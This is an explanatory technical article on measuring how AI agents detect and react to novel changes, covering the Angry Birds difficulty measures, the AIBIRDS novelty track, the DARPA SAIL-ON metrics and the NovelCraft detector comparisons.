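The PID formula counts the chance of failure on the first shot that could succeed, then divides by the number of birds as a rough allowance for further attempts. The result is not the probability that a random player misses the change. If the player picked one of the same three targets at random each time, the probability of missing with all three birds would be $(2/3)^3$, or about 0.30, and it would be zero if the player never repeated a target.

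### What the score is a lower bound on

The measure assumes that the player knows exactly how every object moves in the normal game and notices any deviation. Real players have imperfect expectations and overlook things, so they should find the change at least as hard to detect as the score indicates. Pinto and colleagues therefore call their measure a lower bound on difficulty. They also assume that interactions happen one at a time, which lets them count attempts without making detection easier.

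The bound allows for differences in how well players notice a change, but not in where they aim. In the second arrangement above, a player who shoots at the stone first needs only one bird, not the two assumed in BID. Finding the true minimum over all players would require searching every sequence of shots. PID has a related limitation, which Pinto, Xue and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 version of the paper. When no target is revealing, the calculation continues only from the state that the best shot produces, although a different shot might have cleared a path to the changed object. Even a score of 1 therefore doesn't strictly prove that a change is undetectable.

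The simplified physics can also make a level look harder than it is. The algorithms do not predict where a falling object lands, so they can miss a collision there that would reveal the change. They can also make a level look easier than it is, because they ignore the size of a change. Doubling a block's mass gives the same score as tripling it, although a player with ordinary eyesight would presumably find the larger change easier to see.

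### Twenty human players

Pinto and colleagues tested the measure on people because they found no publicly available Angry Birds agents built to handle novelty. Twenty volunteers first played 10 normal levels as often as they liked. They then played 15 changed levels once each, reporting and describing any change they noticed. The researchers counted the shots each player used before detecting the change.

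The researchers tested three separate changes: pigs fell more slowly, wood was four times as bouncy, and stone blocks could take five times as much damage. For each change, they generated 100 levels, averaged each level's PID and BID, and used that average to divide the levels into easy, medium and hard thirds. They picked the test levels at random from these groups.

For all three changes, the share of players who detected the change was highest in the easy levels and lowest in the hard ones. Every player detected the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, and none did in the hard levels. The number of shots players needed to detect a change also mostly matched the predictions. The exception was the tougher stone, which took fewer shots to detect in medium levels than in easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players noticed the tougher stone early but kept shooting to make sure.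 That would be sensible, since a block might have survived only because the hit was weak.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The fifteen levels covered nine combinations of change and difficulty, an average of fewer than two levels each, so a quirk of one layout could affect a result. The levels were also divided into thirds separately for each change, so a "hard" level for bouncy wood may have a lower score than a "medium" one for slow pigs. Since every test level contained a change, the experiment could not measure how often players would report one in a normal level. Players saw each change in about five levels on average, so they may have known what to look for in the later ones.

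### The AIBIRDS novelty track

In *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues describe a test bed that the same research group at the Australian National University built for comparing artificial agents. At any time during play, agents can request a screenshot or a list of the visible objects with their outlines, colors and identity numbers. Agents that use the list don't have to recognize and track objects themselves, but the list leaves out hidden properties such as friction.

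In 2021 the group used the test bed for a new track of AIBIRDS, an annual competition for Angry Birds agents. Each trial began with 0 to 10 normal games, followed by 40 games that all contained the same change. Entrants knew neither number. After every game, the agent reported its confidence that the change had happened as a number from 0 to 1, and the organizers counted anything above 0.5 as an alarm.

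As in CartPole3D, a trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent raised its first alarm after the change. The organizers subtracted the average number of changed games the agent needed to detect the change from 40, then multiplied the result by the share of correctly detected trials. An agent that always raised its first alarm in the first changed game would therefore score 39.

In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain why they prefer counting trials to using familiar measures such as accuracy. For one change in their Angry Birds experiment, an agent classified 93% of games correctly, and 99% of its alarms came after the change, yet it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. Most games in each trial came after the change, so a few early mistakes hardly affected the first two figures. Accuracy also doesn't show how long an agent took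 to detect the change.

Six teams entered the competition. The last column below gives the points each team earned from changed games in which it killed all the pigs. These points decided the overall winner.

| Entrant | Trials correctly detected | Changed games needed | Detection score | Game points (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 | 28.4 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 | 37.8 |
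| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 | 41.2 |
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 | 49.7 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1 | 2.44 | 36.2 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND won the detection award, although HYDRA detected the change in considerably more trials. This ranking depends on the number of changed games in each trial, which was 40. If the agents' detection rates and delays stayed the same, they would tie at about 48 changed games, and HYDRA would lead by about 41.8 to 40.0 at 60. Angry Birds doesn't require trials of any particular length, and an operator who cared more about missed changes than about delay would choose HYDRA.

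As with balancing in CartPole, how well an agent performed the task was a poor guide to how well it detected changes. OpenMIND came fifth in game points, behind BamBirds, which almost never correctly detected a change. CIMARRON won the competition overall.

The competition's six changes were also quite different from those the difficulty measure was designed for. Four were visible in the game's images or object lists before any shot: a new egg-shaped object, red pigs, an upside-down scene and swapped color channels. The other two were a new type of bird that slid along the ground and a stronger launch for the red bird. Pinto and colleagues had left birds out of their measure because a single shot usually reveals a change in them. An ideal detector should therefore have needed only about one game for any of the six, so most of the failures must have come from the entrants' detectors. OpenMIND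 scored the maximum of 39 for the two changes to how the scene was represented. It scored 19.5 for the new object and new bird, exactly half the maximum, which is what an agent would get by detecting one of them at once in every trial and never correctly detecting the other.

### Comparing people with agents

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a later test bed from the same group, includes more changes that only movement reveals. It combines eight changes with five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects. Forty-seven human players correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, after 1.07 changed games on average. They took slightly longer when the change was invisible until something moved, with averages of 1.19 games for a stronger upward air current and 1.14 for magnetic wooden balls, compared with 1.03 for an object with a new color.

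The agents did much worse. Datalab, a former AIBIRDS champion, correctly detected the change in about 45% of trials on average, and Pig Shooter, which fires only at pigs, in about 15%. Their detectors looked for a shift in the share of games the agent won. Gamage and colleagues point out that this should have been easy in NovPhy, because they designed the changed games so that the old solution no longer worked. But Pig Shooter's results tended to be the same before and after the change, so its detector had little shift to find. When the change was an object's new color, Datalab correctly detected it in only 65% of trials, though it could have found it by checking the colors in its input.

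The size of the gap is harder to interpret because people and agents played trials of different lengths. People had 1 to 4 normal games before the change, while agents had 1 to 40. If every number of normal games in each range were equally likely, a detector with a 2% chance of a false alarm in each normal game would raise no false alarm before the change in 95% of the human trials, but in only 68% of the agent trials. Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe the share of correctly detected trials as independent of the number of normal games, but that is true only for a detector that never raises false alarms. Trial length also affects the average delay. People had only four changed games in which to detect the change, so their average could not exceed four, whereas agents had 40, so late detections could raise their average further.

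### Can difficulty be independent of the agent?

Pinto and colleagues call their measure agent-independent. If it is, an evaluator could calculate the difficulty of each level in advance, then compare agents at equal difficulty. But Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, report as a lesson of the SAIL-ON program that a task's difficulty "depends heavily on the abilities of the agent". *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), like Goel and colleagues, treats novelty itself as specific to an agent. In Goel and colleagues' example, a mass spectrometer may be new to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it. They say novelty also depends on an agent's sensors and the actions it can take.

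The lower bound partly addresses this objection because it assumes the best possible knowledge and attention, so differences between agents in those abilities can't affect the score. If the changed block cannot move, even an expert can't detect the change by playing, and an evaluator can remove that level or report it separately. The same bound applies to all agents that have the same slingshot and can see the same movements. It would have to be calculated differently for an agent that receives only a picture of the scene after everything has settled, because that agent would never see a block slide.

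Differences in aim are harder to remove. Pig Shooter would never hit the stone block in the three-target level, because it would aim every bird at the shielded pigs and hit the platforms instead. The level's average score is 0.11, close to the easy end of the scale, but this agent could not detect the change. PID and BID represent two ways of choosing shots, and an agent that chooses differently may find the levels difficult in a different order. The human results suggest that people's choices were close enough for the easy, medium and hard groups to make sense, but they don't establish this for software agents.

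In a related paper, *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) try to predict how hard it is to keep winning after a change, rather than how hard the change is to detect. Earlier theory required an optimal agent, which they argue may be hard to obtain, so they use 50 randomly initialized agents to sample winning moves before and after the change. They rate a change as harder when the two sets of moves differ more and when more winning moves disappear. Agents designed to handle novelty won 39% of games with changes rated easy, 39% with medium ones and 22% with hard ones. Ratings of individual changes were less reliable. One "medium" change cut the agents' win rate by 19 percentage points, while two of the three "hard" ones cut it by 13 and 10. The researchers suggest that the randomness of the sampling agents may explain some of the errors.

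*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) focuses even less on the individual agent. It argues that the complexity of a whole domain helps predict how hard changes in it are to detect. Such a measure might help compare Angry Birds with CartPole, but it could not distinguish two Angry Birds levels that differ only in whether a platform blocks the path to the changed stone.

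For a particular agent, an evaluator can record the shots instead of predicting the agent's aim. Zollicoffer and colleagues time a detector from the first step at which the change is observable. The evaluator can apply this rule directly, because the simulator records which shot first moved the changed block in a way that revealed the change. The number of shots before that one measures the agent's choice of targets. Pig Shooter would have no detector score for the three-target level, because it would never have received any evidence of the change.

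## Secret changes in DARPA's SAIL-ON evaluations

CartPole and Angry Birds were test domains in SAIL-ON, which DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. When it announced the program, DARPA (2019) said AI had succeeded at Go and chess, where the rules are fixed, but had trouble adapting to the changing conditions soldiers face.

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, criticized research in which the same people develop a solution and create the novelties that test it. Even an honest researcher in that position may build an agent that handles the changes they had in mind and little else. DARPA therefore assigned these jobs to different teams. Some would write software that introduces changes into a domain, others would build agents, and a government group would check the results and run a final test on a military task.

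According to Holder and colleagues, the program selected six evaluation teams and ten agent teams and kept a firewall between them. Because the firewall couldn't stop a team from building knowledge of one game into its agent, each agent also had to work in several domains. The interactive domains were Angry Birds, CartPole, Monopoly, a version of Minecraft and the shooting game ViZDoom. In the perceptual domains, agents classified images or recognized activities and could not affect what they saw next.

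### Eight types of change

DARPA's call included a provisional list of novelty types and invited applicants to correct it. The teams revised the list several times. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* gives an earlier version, with "rules" instead of "environment". The final version has eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
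|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act | The opponent plays unfamiliar openings |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops start on each other's squares |
| Interactions | Behavior that affects several things | Capturing a piece also costs the agent a piece |
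| Environment | Conditions not tied to any one thing | All pieces advance one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Winning requires capturing one piece of each kind |
| Events | Chains of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list sorts changes by what is different in the world, regardless of what evidence reaches the agent. An agent can see a wider board before the first move, but it can't see the new capture rule until someone takes a piece. If it receives only the positions of the pieces, it can never detect a slower opponent. The labels are also open to interpretation. The CartPole3D team, for example, interpreted "relations" as a tilted floor and later found that it meant something else.

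### One trial, start to finish

Monopoly makes a convenient example. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe trials of 100 games against three opponents that the evaluators had programmed. The change could arrive in any game and then stayed. Suppose it arrives in game 31. Under the program's general procedure, the trial would go like this:

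1. Before the trial, the agent learns from normal games. So does a baseline, a strong player of the ordinary game with no means of handling novelty.
2. The agent plays 30 normal games. After each one, the evaluators record its result and its estimate of the probability that something has changed.
3. From game 31 on, a player needs a different number of properties to complete a color set. Nobody tells the agent.
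4. After game 34, the agent's estimate passes its alarm threshold, which counts as declaring a change. Three changed games have gone by without an alarm.
5. The baseline goes through the same sequence. Its win rate typically falls at game 31 and stays down, whereas a successful agent's win rate recovers.
6. The evaluators reset the agent, so that nothing it learned carries over, and start another trial with the change in a different place.

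Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built a Monopoly agent that records what it expects of the game, such as rents and dice odds. It can read some changes directly from the description of the board. It discovers others only by acting, such as by selling a property and seeing what the bank pays. To detect loaded dice, it has to estimate the new odds from many rolls. An average detection delay over all these changes therefore combines changes the agent can read immediately with changes that take many rolls to detect.

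The program also ran tests in which agents did not have to find the change. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, part of the documentation for the program's software, describes the two conditions for image and video tests. Under "system detection", the agent receives small batches of items and must report whether the world has changed and classify each item as a known class or as unknown. Under "given detection", the agent receives a hint, called the red light, that identifies in advance the first item after the change.

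Only the system detection condition measures detection itself, but comparing an agent's task performance under the two conditions helps to locate its weakness. If the agent does much better with the red light, a better detector would probably help it. If it does equally badly with and without the light, the weakness is in what it does after a change.

### Three detection scores and their variants

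Holder and colleagues list three measures of detection:

- CDT is the share of trials that the agent detects correctly, meaning that it declares a change only after the change has happened.
- FN-CDT is the mean number of changed instances that pass before the agent detects the change, counting correctly detected trials only. An instance is one game, episode or image.
- FP is the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.

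Under these definitions, every trial is a correct detection, a false alarm, or a miss. In the Minecraft-like domain Polycraft, for example, the basic version of Goel and colleagues' agent had a CDT of 83.3% and an FP of 3.2%, so it must have missed the change in the other 13.5% of trials.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, part of the program's own software documentation, defines two of the three measures differently. It counts a trial as correctly detected if the agent declares a change after it happens, and the formula does not rule out an earlier false alarm. Read literally, the formula would make our Monopoly trial both correct and spoiled if the agent raised alarms at games 10 and 34. For the delay, the documentation counts every changed instance that the agent labels normal, including any after the first alarm. If the agent raised the alarm after game 34 and then withdrew it for ten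 games, its delay would be 3 according to Holder and colleagues and 13 according to the documentation.

Gamage and colleagues count the game in which the agent detects the change, so the shortest possible delay in their Angry Birds experiments is 1, not 0. Counting one more game makes little difference to a delay of 30 games, but it would more than double the basic agent's mean delay in Polycraft, which was 0.69 episodes.

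### The cost of averaging only successes

Suppose two agents face the same 100 changes, 50 easy to detect and 50 hard. Agent A detects each easy change after 2 instances and misses all the hard ones. Agent B also detects each easy change after 2 instances, and it detects each hard one after 20. Neither raises a false alarm.

A's mean delay is 2, and B's is $(50 \times 2 + 50 \times 20)/100 = 11$. B looks more than five times slower, although it is never slower than A on any change and finds 50 that A misses. B's average is worse because it includes the delays on those 50 hard changes. The share of correct trials, 50% for A and 100% for B, reveals the problem here but does not give a corrected delay.

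Pinto and colleagues, who proposed both measures for general use, noticed that an agent with few, fast detections can be hard to compare with one that has many slow ones. They generally prefer the second because it has more potential to improve. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for choosing a research direction, but it is less helpful to an operator who needs to know how long a robot will carry on in a changed warehouse.

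One remedy is to count each failed trial as taking the full number of changed instances. With 70 changed instances per trial, A's mean becomes 36 and B's stays at 11. In one of Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds cases, an agent detected the change in 54% of trials, after an average of 52.9 games, with no false alarms. Each trial had 100 changed games, so counting each miss as 100 raises the mean to about 75.

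The detection score in the AIBIRDS novelty track did this implicitly, since it ranks agents exactly as if each failure counted as 40 games. The penalty depends on trial length, so OpenMIND's narrow lead over HYDRA would have vanished in longer trials. An evaluator can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting the share of changes detected within 2 instances, within 20, and so on. A and B would tie at 50% within 2 instances, and B would lead 100% to 50% within 20.

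Evaluators can also hold the share of misses constant. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) compares methods for spotting blocked rain gauges. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. For a given rate of missed blockages, the paper plots each method's delay against its false-alarm rate, in an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. To compare A and B this way, an evaluator would raise B's threshold until B also missed half the changes, then compare both the delays and the false alarms.

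Pinto and colleagues considered AMOC curves but rejected them, because the curves use the rate of false alarms and they cared only whether a trial contained any. An evaluator could replace that rate with the share of trials that had at least one false alarm. The definition of the false-alarm rate matters in any case, because Tematelewo's is the fraction of alarms that are false, which depends on how often gauges really fail.

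A more serious obstacle is that the curve requires results at many thresholds. An analyst can recompute a rain gauge's alarms for each threshold from stored data. But a game-playing agent may start to explore when its own alarm goes off, so a different threshold would have led to different observations, and the evaluators would have to rerun the trials.

### Why longer trials punish false alarms

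Pinto and colleagues argue that all false alarms are equally bad, because an agent that raises one can't know how many normal instances remain. But as with the agents in NovPhy, a longer run of normal instances makes a spoiled trial more likely. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each instance, independently of the others, the share of trials it spoils before the change is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\% \quad \text{after 30 normal instances, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \quad \text{after 100.}$$

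The same detector can get at most 74% of trials right in the shorter test and 37% in the longer one, even if it detects every change immediately. To limit spoiled trials to 5%, its designers would need to lower its false-alarm rate to about 0.17% per instance for the shorter test and 0.05% for the longer one.

Real false alarms are seldom independent. A detector that raises a false alarm on one strange game may well do so again on the next, and clustered false alarms spoil fewer trials at the same average rate. The calculation still gives a sense of scale. In Polycraft, Goel and colleagues' image-based detector raised a false alarm in 34.1% of trials. If those trials had 15 normal episodes each, which was the average in a separate test of the same detector, a false alarm rate of only about 2.7% per episode would produce that figure.

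SAIL-ON's evaluators varied when the change occurred, so a published FP or CDT averages over trials with different numbers of normal instances. Reporting how many normal instances each trial had, or the false-alarm rate per normal instance, would make results from different domains easier to compare.

### Measuring the reaction

The other SAIL-ON measures concern how well the agent performs its task after the change. Let $P$ be average performance, such as the share of games won. Holder and colleagues define novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) as

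$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{baseline, after}}}.$$

NRP compares the agent's performance after the change with the baseline's performance before it, while PTI compares the two after the change. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 40% after it, while the agent wins a steady 60% after it. NRP is then $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$, so the agent does worse than the baseline did under normal conditions. PTI is $0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60$, where 0.5 would mean that the agent did as well as the baseline.

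The evaluators calculate both measures over all instances after the change and again over the first 10%. They also calculate PTI over the last 10%, which gives the asymptotic version, APTI. The software documentation calculates NRP over only the last 100 samples. If an agent wins 30% of the first 100 changed games and 80% of the next 100, its overall NRP is 0.69 by the 2025 definition but a perfect 1.0 by the documentation's, which leaves out the first 100 games, when the agent was still recovering.

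The documentation also defines APTI as the agent's performance divided by the baseline's, which gives 1.5 instead of 0.60 in the steady example. Pinto and colleagues define NRP in yet another way, as the agent's performance divided by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance, which gives 0.43 instead of 0.75. The documentation covers only perceptual domains and three levels of novelty, so it may describe an earlier stage of the program. Depending on the source, an NRP of 0.5 can mean that an agent fully matched the normal standard or that it achieved half of it.

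Pinto and colleagues point out that NRP is also unreliable when a change makes the task easier. If rents fall and everyone stays solvent for longer, an agent may get a high NRP without adapting. PTI avoids this problem because the baseline benefits from the same change.

### Good reactions without detection

Holder and colleagues conclude from the program's three major evaluations that an agent's performance after a change does not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. Some agents were resilient because their way of playing did not rely on whatever had changed. Detection also takes resources that an agent could have used for the task.

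The article gives no figures for this, but results from individual teams support it. An independent evaluator tested Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent on changes that the team never saw. The agent won 76.5% of normal games. When the evaluator made "hard" changes to the game's representation, such as the positions of properties, the agent detected them in only 32% of trials but won 81.6% of its games. With "hard" new classes of objects or actions, it detected the change in 48% of trials and won 28.9% of its games. No rival detected those changes in more than 24% of trials, but one won 43.2% of its games.

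The Polycraft results are similar. The agent there has to gather materials and build a pogo stick while a competitor tries to do the same. Goel and colleagues tested several versions of their agent in 864 trials, using changes that a separate team had designed and mostly concealed from them. The version that detected changes in the most trials (88.7%) and had the fewest false alarms also had the lowest NRP, 68.1%. The version with the highest NRP, 74.2%, detected changes in 84.7% of trials.

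Goel and colleagues warn that NRP counts the cost of every action, which penalizes agents that explore. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with the best detection also completed its task least often, in 61.9% of episodes compared with 66.6%. The differences are small, though, and the team ran each version through the trials only once. The contrast between types of change is much larger, and detecting a change helps little if the agent has no way around the obstacle. The basic agent detected 61.1% of action changes and had an NRP of 103% on them, whereas it detected 92.2% of environment changes and had an NRP of 44.2%.

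For the program's military domain, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, give an agent 1 point for winning after detecting and characterizing a change, half a point for detecting it and justifiably aborting the mission, and none for failure. Their scheme has no category for an agent that completes the mission without noticing the change. Holder and colleagues also found that characterizing a change, which agents had to do in the final phase, did not significantly improve adaptation.

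Another lesson is that interactive and perceptual domains differ in how a system gets information. An agent in a game can look for evidence and gets feedback whenever it acts, while an image classifier has to wait for the next image and may need someone to supply labels.

The ability to look for evidence is useful only if the agent uses it. In one Polycraft change, the competitor becomes willing to trade. If it also starts to behave like a trader, Goel and colleagues' model of other agents detects the change quickly. In another variant, the competitor behaves almost as usual unless the agent approaches it. The model never detected this variant, although the agent could have found the evidence by walking a short distance to the competitor.

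The evaluation teams also tried to grade difficulty in advance, labeling changes easy, medium or hard. Holder and colleagues conclude that no clear set of variables determines how hard a task will be. In Monopoly, harder labels did not consistently mean worse results. From easy to hard, detection of new classes rose from 40% to 48% while wins fell from 71.1% to 28.9%. For changes in representation, detection fell from 52% to 32% while wins rose from 75.0% to 81.6%. The detection percentages appear to come from roughly 25 to 31 trials, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the opposite trends in wins are harder to explain by chance.

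### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall, which hides the changes and the methods for generating them, makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider it essential. In the Monopoly paper, for example, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not say what the "hard" changes were, because the evaluator was still concealing them for future tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 68% of representation trials without a correct detection contained changes that a better detector would have caught, or changes that left almost no trace in the agent's observations.

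The timing of a change is secret, as well as its content. In Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment, each trial began with between 10 and 20 normal games, and the agents did not know this. A program that knew the range could ignore the game and always declare a change at game 21. It would get every trial right, with no false alarms and, if every number in the range were equally likely, a mean delay of 5 games. That would beat nine of the ten results the researchers report.

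In open test beds, by contrast, the changes are public. *NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, offers four small crafting tasks with 12 possible changes in each, and anyone can download the code and rerun the experiments. The team's own planning agent was tested on three changes per task and detected all of them. Each test had ten episodes, and the change always came in the sixth. The detection measure recorded only whether the agent reported the change, so a program that always announced one in episode six would also have scored 100%.

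Nothing suggests that the planning agent relied on the timing. The changes it faced added a fence, an axe, or a useless arrow or spring, and an agent that reads a list of the objects around it could notice an unfamiliar name immediately. But the same team chose the changes and adapted the agent, the arrangement DARPA had criticized in 2019.

Openness did help the team understand a strange result. They shuffled the effects of a learning agent's actions, so that "turn left" might move it forward, and its average performance hardly suffered. When they inspected individual trials, they found that some shuffles had probably swapped only two actions, while performance collapsed at first in trials where every action had changed. The average therefore combined small changes with large ones. An outside team that received only a score from behind a firewall could not have discovered this.

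*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a more flexible successor that supports several kinds of agent. Its five measures cover performance before the change, the immediate loss, the time needed to adapt, performance after adapting, and how quickly the agent then completes the task, but none measures detection. One of the changes adds a chest that contains everything the agent needs. Two of the four agents tested react only when an action fails, and adding the chest doesn't cause any action to fail. Their entries in the results table are therefore blank, on the grounds that the chest is not a novelty for them. An evaluator who defined novelty as a change in the world or in the observations would have recorded that both agents ignored the chest.

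A generator that produces changes at random could have some of the advantages of both approaches. In its call, DARPA preferred unpredictable generators to a fixed list of prepared situations. An evaluator could publish such a generator, draw the test changes with a secret random seed, and release the seed afterward so others could repeat the test. Designers could still study the kinds of change the generator makes, but they wouldn't know in advance which changes their agents would face.

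Concealed changes are not necessarily harder to detect. Goel and colleagues set the threshold of their Polycraft image detector using changes they knew about, then tested it on concealed changes from an outside team. The detector flagged 14.4 percentage points more of the changed episodes, but it also wrongly flagged 10.1 points more of the normal ones. They suggest that the outside team's changes were easier to see and that its normal episodes included unfamiliar views.

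## How inputs and scoring rules reorder detectors in NovelCraft

Goel and colleagues' Polycraft agents chose their own actions, so two versions of an agent could gather different evidence about the same change. Recording one agent and giving every detector the same recording removes that difference. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) does this with a dataset built on the same task, making a pogo stick in a modified Minecraft.

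The recorded agent follows a plan of roughly 60 actions. For each action, the dataset contains a 256-by-256-pixel image of the agent's view afterward and a text file with the symbolic state of the world. The text file gives the name and position of every object, including those out of view, and lists what the agent is carrying. Feeney and colleagues changed at most one thing per episode. In most changed episodes, they inserted one of 51 kinds of object, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT, that neither help nor hinder the task. In others, they put fences around the trees or added a tree species that yields more.

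The agent navigates using the symbolic state and ignores the images. It never turns to get a better look at a strange object at the edge of an image, so the images show the object only if the agent's route happens to bring it into view.

### What one frame can show

In the CartPole framework's terms, an inserted jukebox is a world novelty in every frame because it is always in the world. For an image detector, it is an observation novelty only in the frames that show it. In the others, it may be behind a tree, outside the picture or too far away to make out.

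Feeney and colleagues therefore labeled frames by how much of the image the new object covered. To count the object's pixels, they rebuilt each view in 3D software from the positions in the text files. From the modified episodes, they discarded frames where the object covered less than 1% of the image, an area of about 26 by 26 pixels. This left 3,530 of the 20,988 frames in the novel test episodes.

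This rule removes frames with almost nothing to detect, but it also removes borderline ones, so the scores measure how well a detector handles clear sightings, not how early in an approach it notices something. The remaining frames are unevenly spread over the 44 novel classes in the test. The unfamiliar tree alone supplies 619 of them, while the whole dataset has only 18 usable frames of water lilies.

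In the image test, "normal" includes fences, anvils, sand and coal blocks as well as the standard world, because all of these appear in the training data. A detector that flags a fence has therefore raised a false alarm.

### Five image detectors

The table shows how five detectors did after training on the basic dataset. Precision is the share of a detector's flagged frames that are novel, and recall is the share of novel frames that it flags. Feeney and colleagues weighted the test so that a quarter of the frames were novel, which means flagging every frame gives a precision of 25%.

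| Detector | What raises the novelty score | AUROC | Recall at 80% precision | Normal frames flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | Distance from the clusters that known classes form inside a neural network | 0.81 | 2.75% | 53% |
| ODIN | Low confidence of one image classifier, after rescaling | 0.66 | 0.14% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | Low average confidence of five image classifiers | 0.59 | 5.86% | 100% |
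| One-class SVM | Falling outside a boundary drawn around normal images | 0.58 | 0% | 100% |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of small patches of the image | 0.58 | 5.41% | 90% |

NDCC, a recent method designed for novelty detection, has by far the highest AUROC. It is also the best choice for an operator who must catch 95% of novel frames and can tolerate many false alarms. But if four out of five alarms must be correct, the ensemble and the autoencoder each catch about twice as many novel frames as NDCC.

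The evidence for that reversal rests on only a few false alarms. The test has 890 normal frames, and the published rates work out to two false alarms for NDCC and four each for the ensemble and the autoencoder, so a couple of odd normal frames could have changed the order. When Feeney and colleagues trained the detectors on about 126,000 more normal frames, recall at 80% precision was nearly equal, at 2.6% for NDCC, 2.9% for the ensemble and 2.7% for the autoencoder. NDCC's AUROC was still 19 points above the ensemble's, but that lead gave it no advantage when false alarms had to be rare. Feeney and colleagues had also tuned the novelty detectors for AUROC, using five kinds of novel object set aside for tuning, and tuning for rare false alarms might have produced a different order.

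Area under the precision–recall curve, which researchers often recommend when novel cases are rare, can also mislead. With the extra training data, the ensemble's reported area was 62%, the highest of the five. Yet the paper describes the one-class SVM, whose area was only 30%, as having better precision at every recall above 10%. That would limit the ensemble's area to about 40%. One possible cause of the discrepancy is that the ensemble gave many frames the same score. Drawing a straight line across such a block of ties, from high precision down to 25%, adds area that can't be achieved at any threshold.

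### How two curves cross

Suppose detector A responds to any unfamiliar view. It gives every new object a fairly high novelty score, but it scores 5% of normal frames even higher, such as those taken with the camera pressed against a tree trunk. The new objects' scores are spread evenly among those of the next-highest-scoring 30% of normal frames. Detector B responds only to bright colors. It scores the 30% of new objects that are brightly colored above every normal frame and does no better than chance on the rest.

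| Normal frames flagged | New objects caught by A | New objects caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 31% |
| 5% | 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 17% | 37% |
| 20% | 50% | 44% |
| 35% | 100% | 55% |

A's AUROC is 0.80 and B's is 0.65. Their ROC curves cross where the detectors flag about 18% of normal frames. At that rate, an agent that takes a picture every second would raise a false alarm roughly every six seconds, and B is the better choice for anyone who needs fewer false alarms. AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, so most of A's advantage comes from settings that nobody would use.

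### Images versus symbolic states

A detector that reads the text files could spot an inserted object immediately by its unfamiliar name, as an agent could in NovelGridworlds. To compare such detectors with image detectors, Feeney and colleagues therefore masked unfamiliar names and tested only changes that affect play: the fences, the new tree, and two new characters, one that helps the agent and one that steals from it. Fences counted as novel in this test, though they were normal in the image test.

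The symbolic detector predicts each frame from the previous two or five, using the agent's item counts, the item in its hand and the object in front of it, and its score is the prediction error. The image detector is an autoencoder, and the combined detector adds the two scores after putting them on a common scale. An episode's score is its highest frame score. The table gives results at a threshold chosen for 95% precision, with the symbolic detector using five frames.

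| Input | AUROC | Changed episodes flagged | Normal episodes flagged | Mean delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.82 | 66% | 19% | 14.4 |
| Symbolic states | 0.82 | 5% | 1.5% | 32.9 |
| Both | 0.85 | 75% | 22% | 12.7 |

Detectors using images and those using symbolic states tie on AUROC but catch very different shares of the changed episodes. Combining the two inputs gives the best result, though not reliably. When its symbolic part used two frames instead of five, the combined detector's AUROC fell only to 0.80, but it flagged just 5% of changed episodes. Apparently, a few high-scoring normal episodes can raise the threshold a lot.

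A precision of 95% is also less strict than it sounds, because changed episodes make up about 85% of this test, judging by the published figures. A detector can flag a fifth of all normal episodes and still reach that precision. If only one episode in ten contained a change, all three detectors would fall to about 27% precision at the same thresholds.

These results don't establish that images carry more information than symbolic states. The symbolic detector ignores object positions, and the masking removed the names, which were the most obvious clue. With the names left in, symbolic input would probably have easily outperformed images.

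### Frames, episodes and alarms

NDCC's recall is only 2.75% per frame, but an agent may see a new object in a dozen frames. If the frames were independent, NDCC would flag at least one of 12 novel frames in 28% of episodes, and the ensemble would do so in 52%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. NDCC would raise at least one in about 10% of normal 50-frame episodes, and the ensemble would do so in 20%. Neighboring frames look alike, so the true figures are probably lower, but the same detector can still look very different when scored per frame and per episode.

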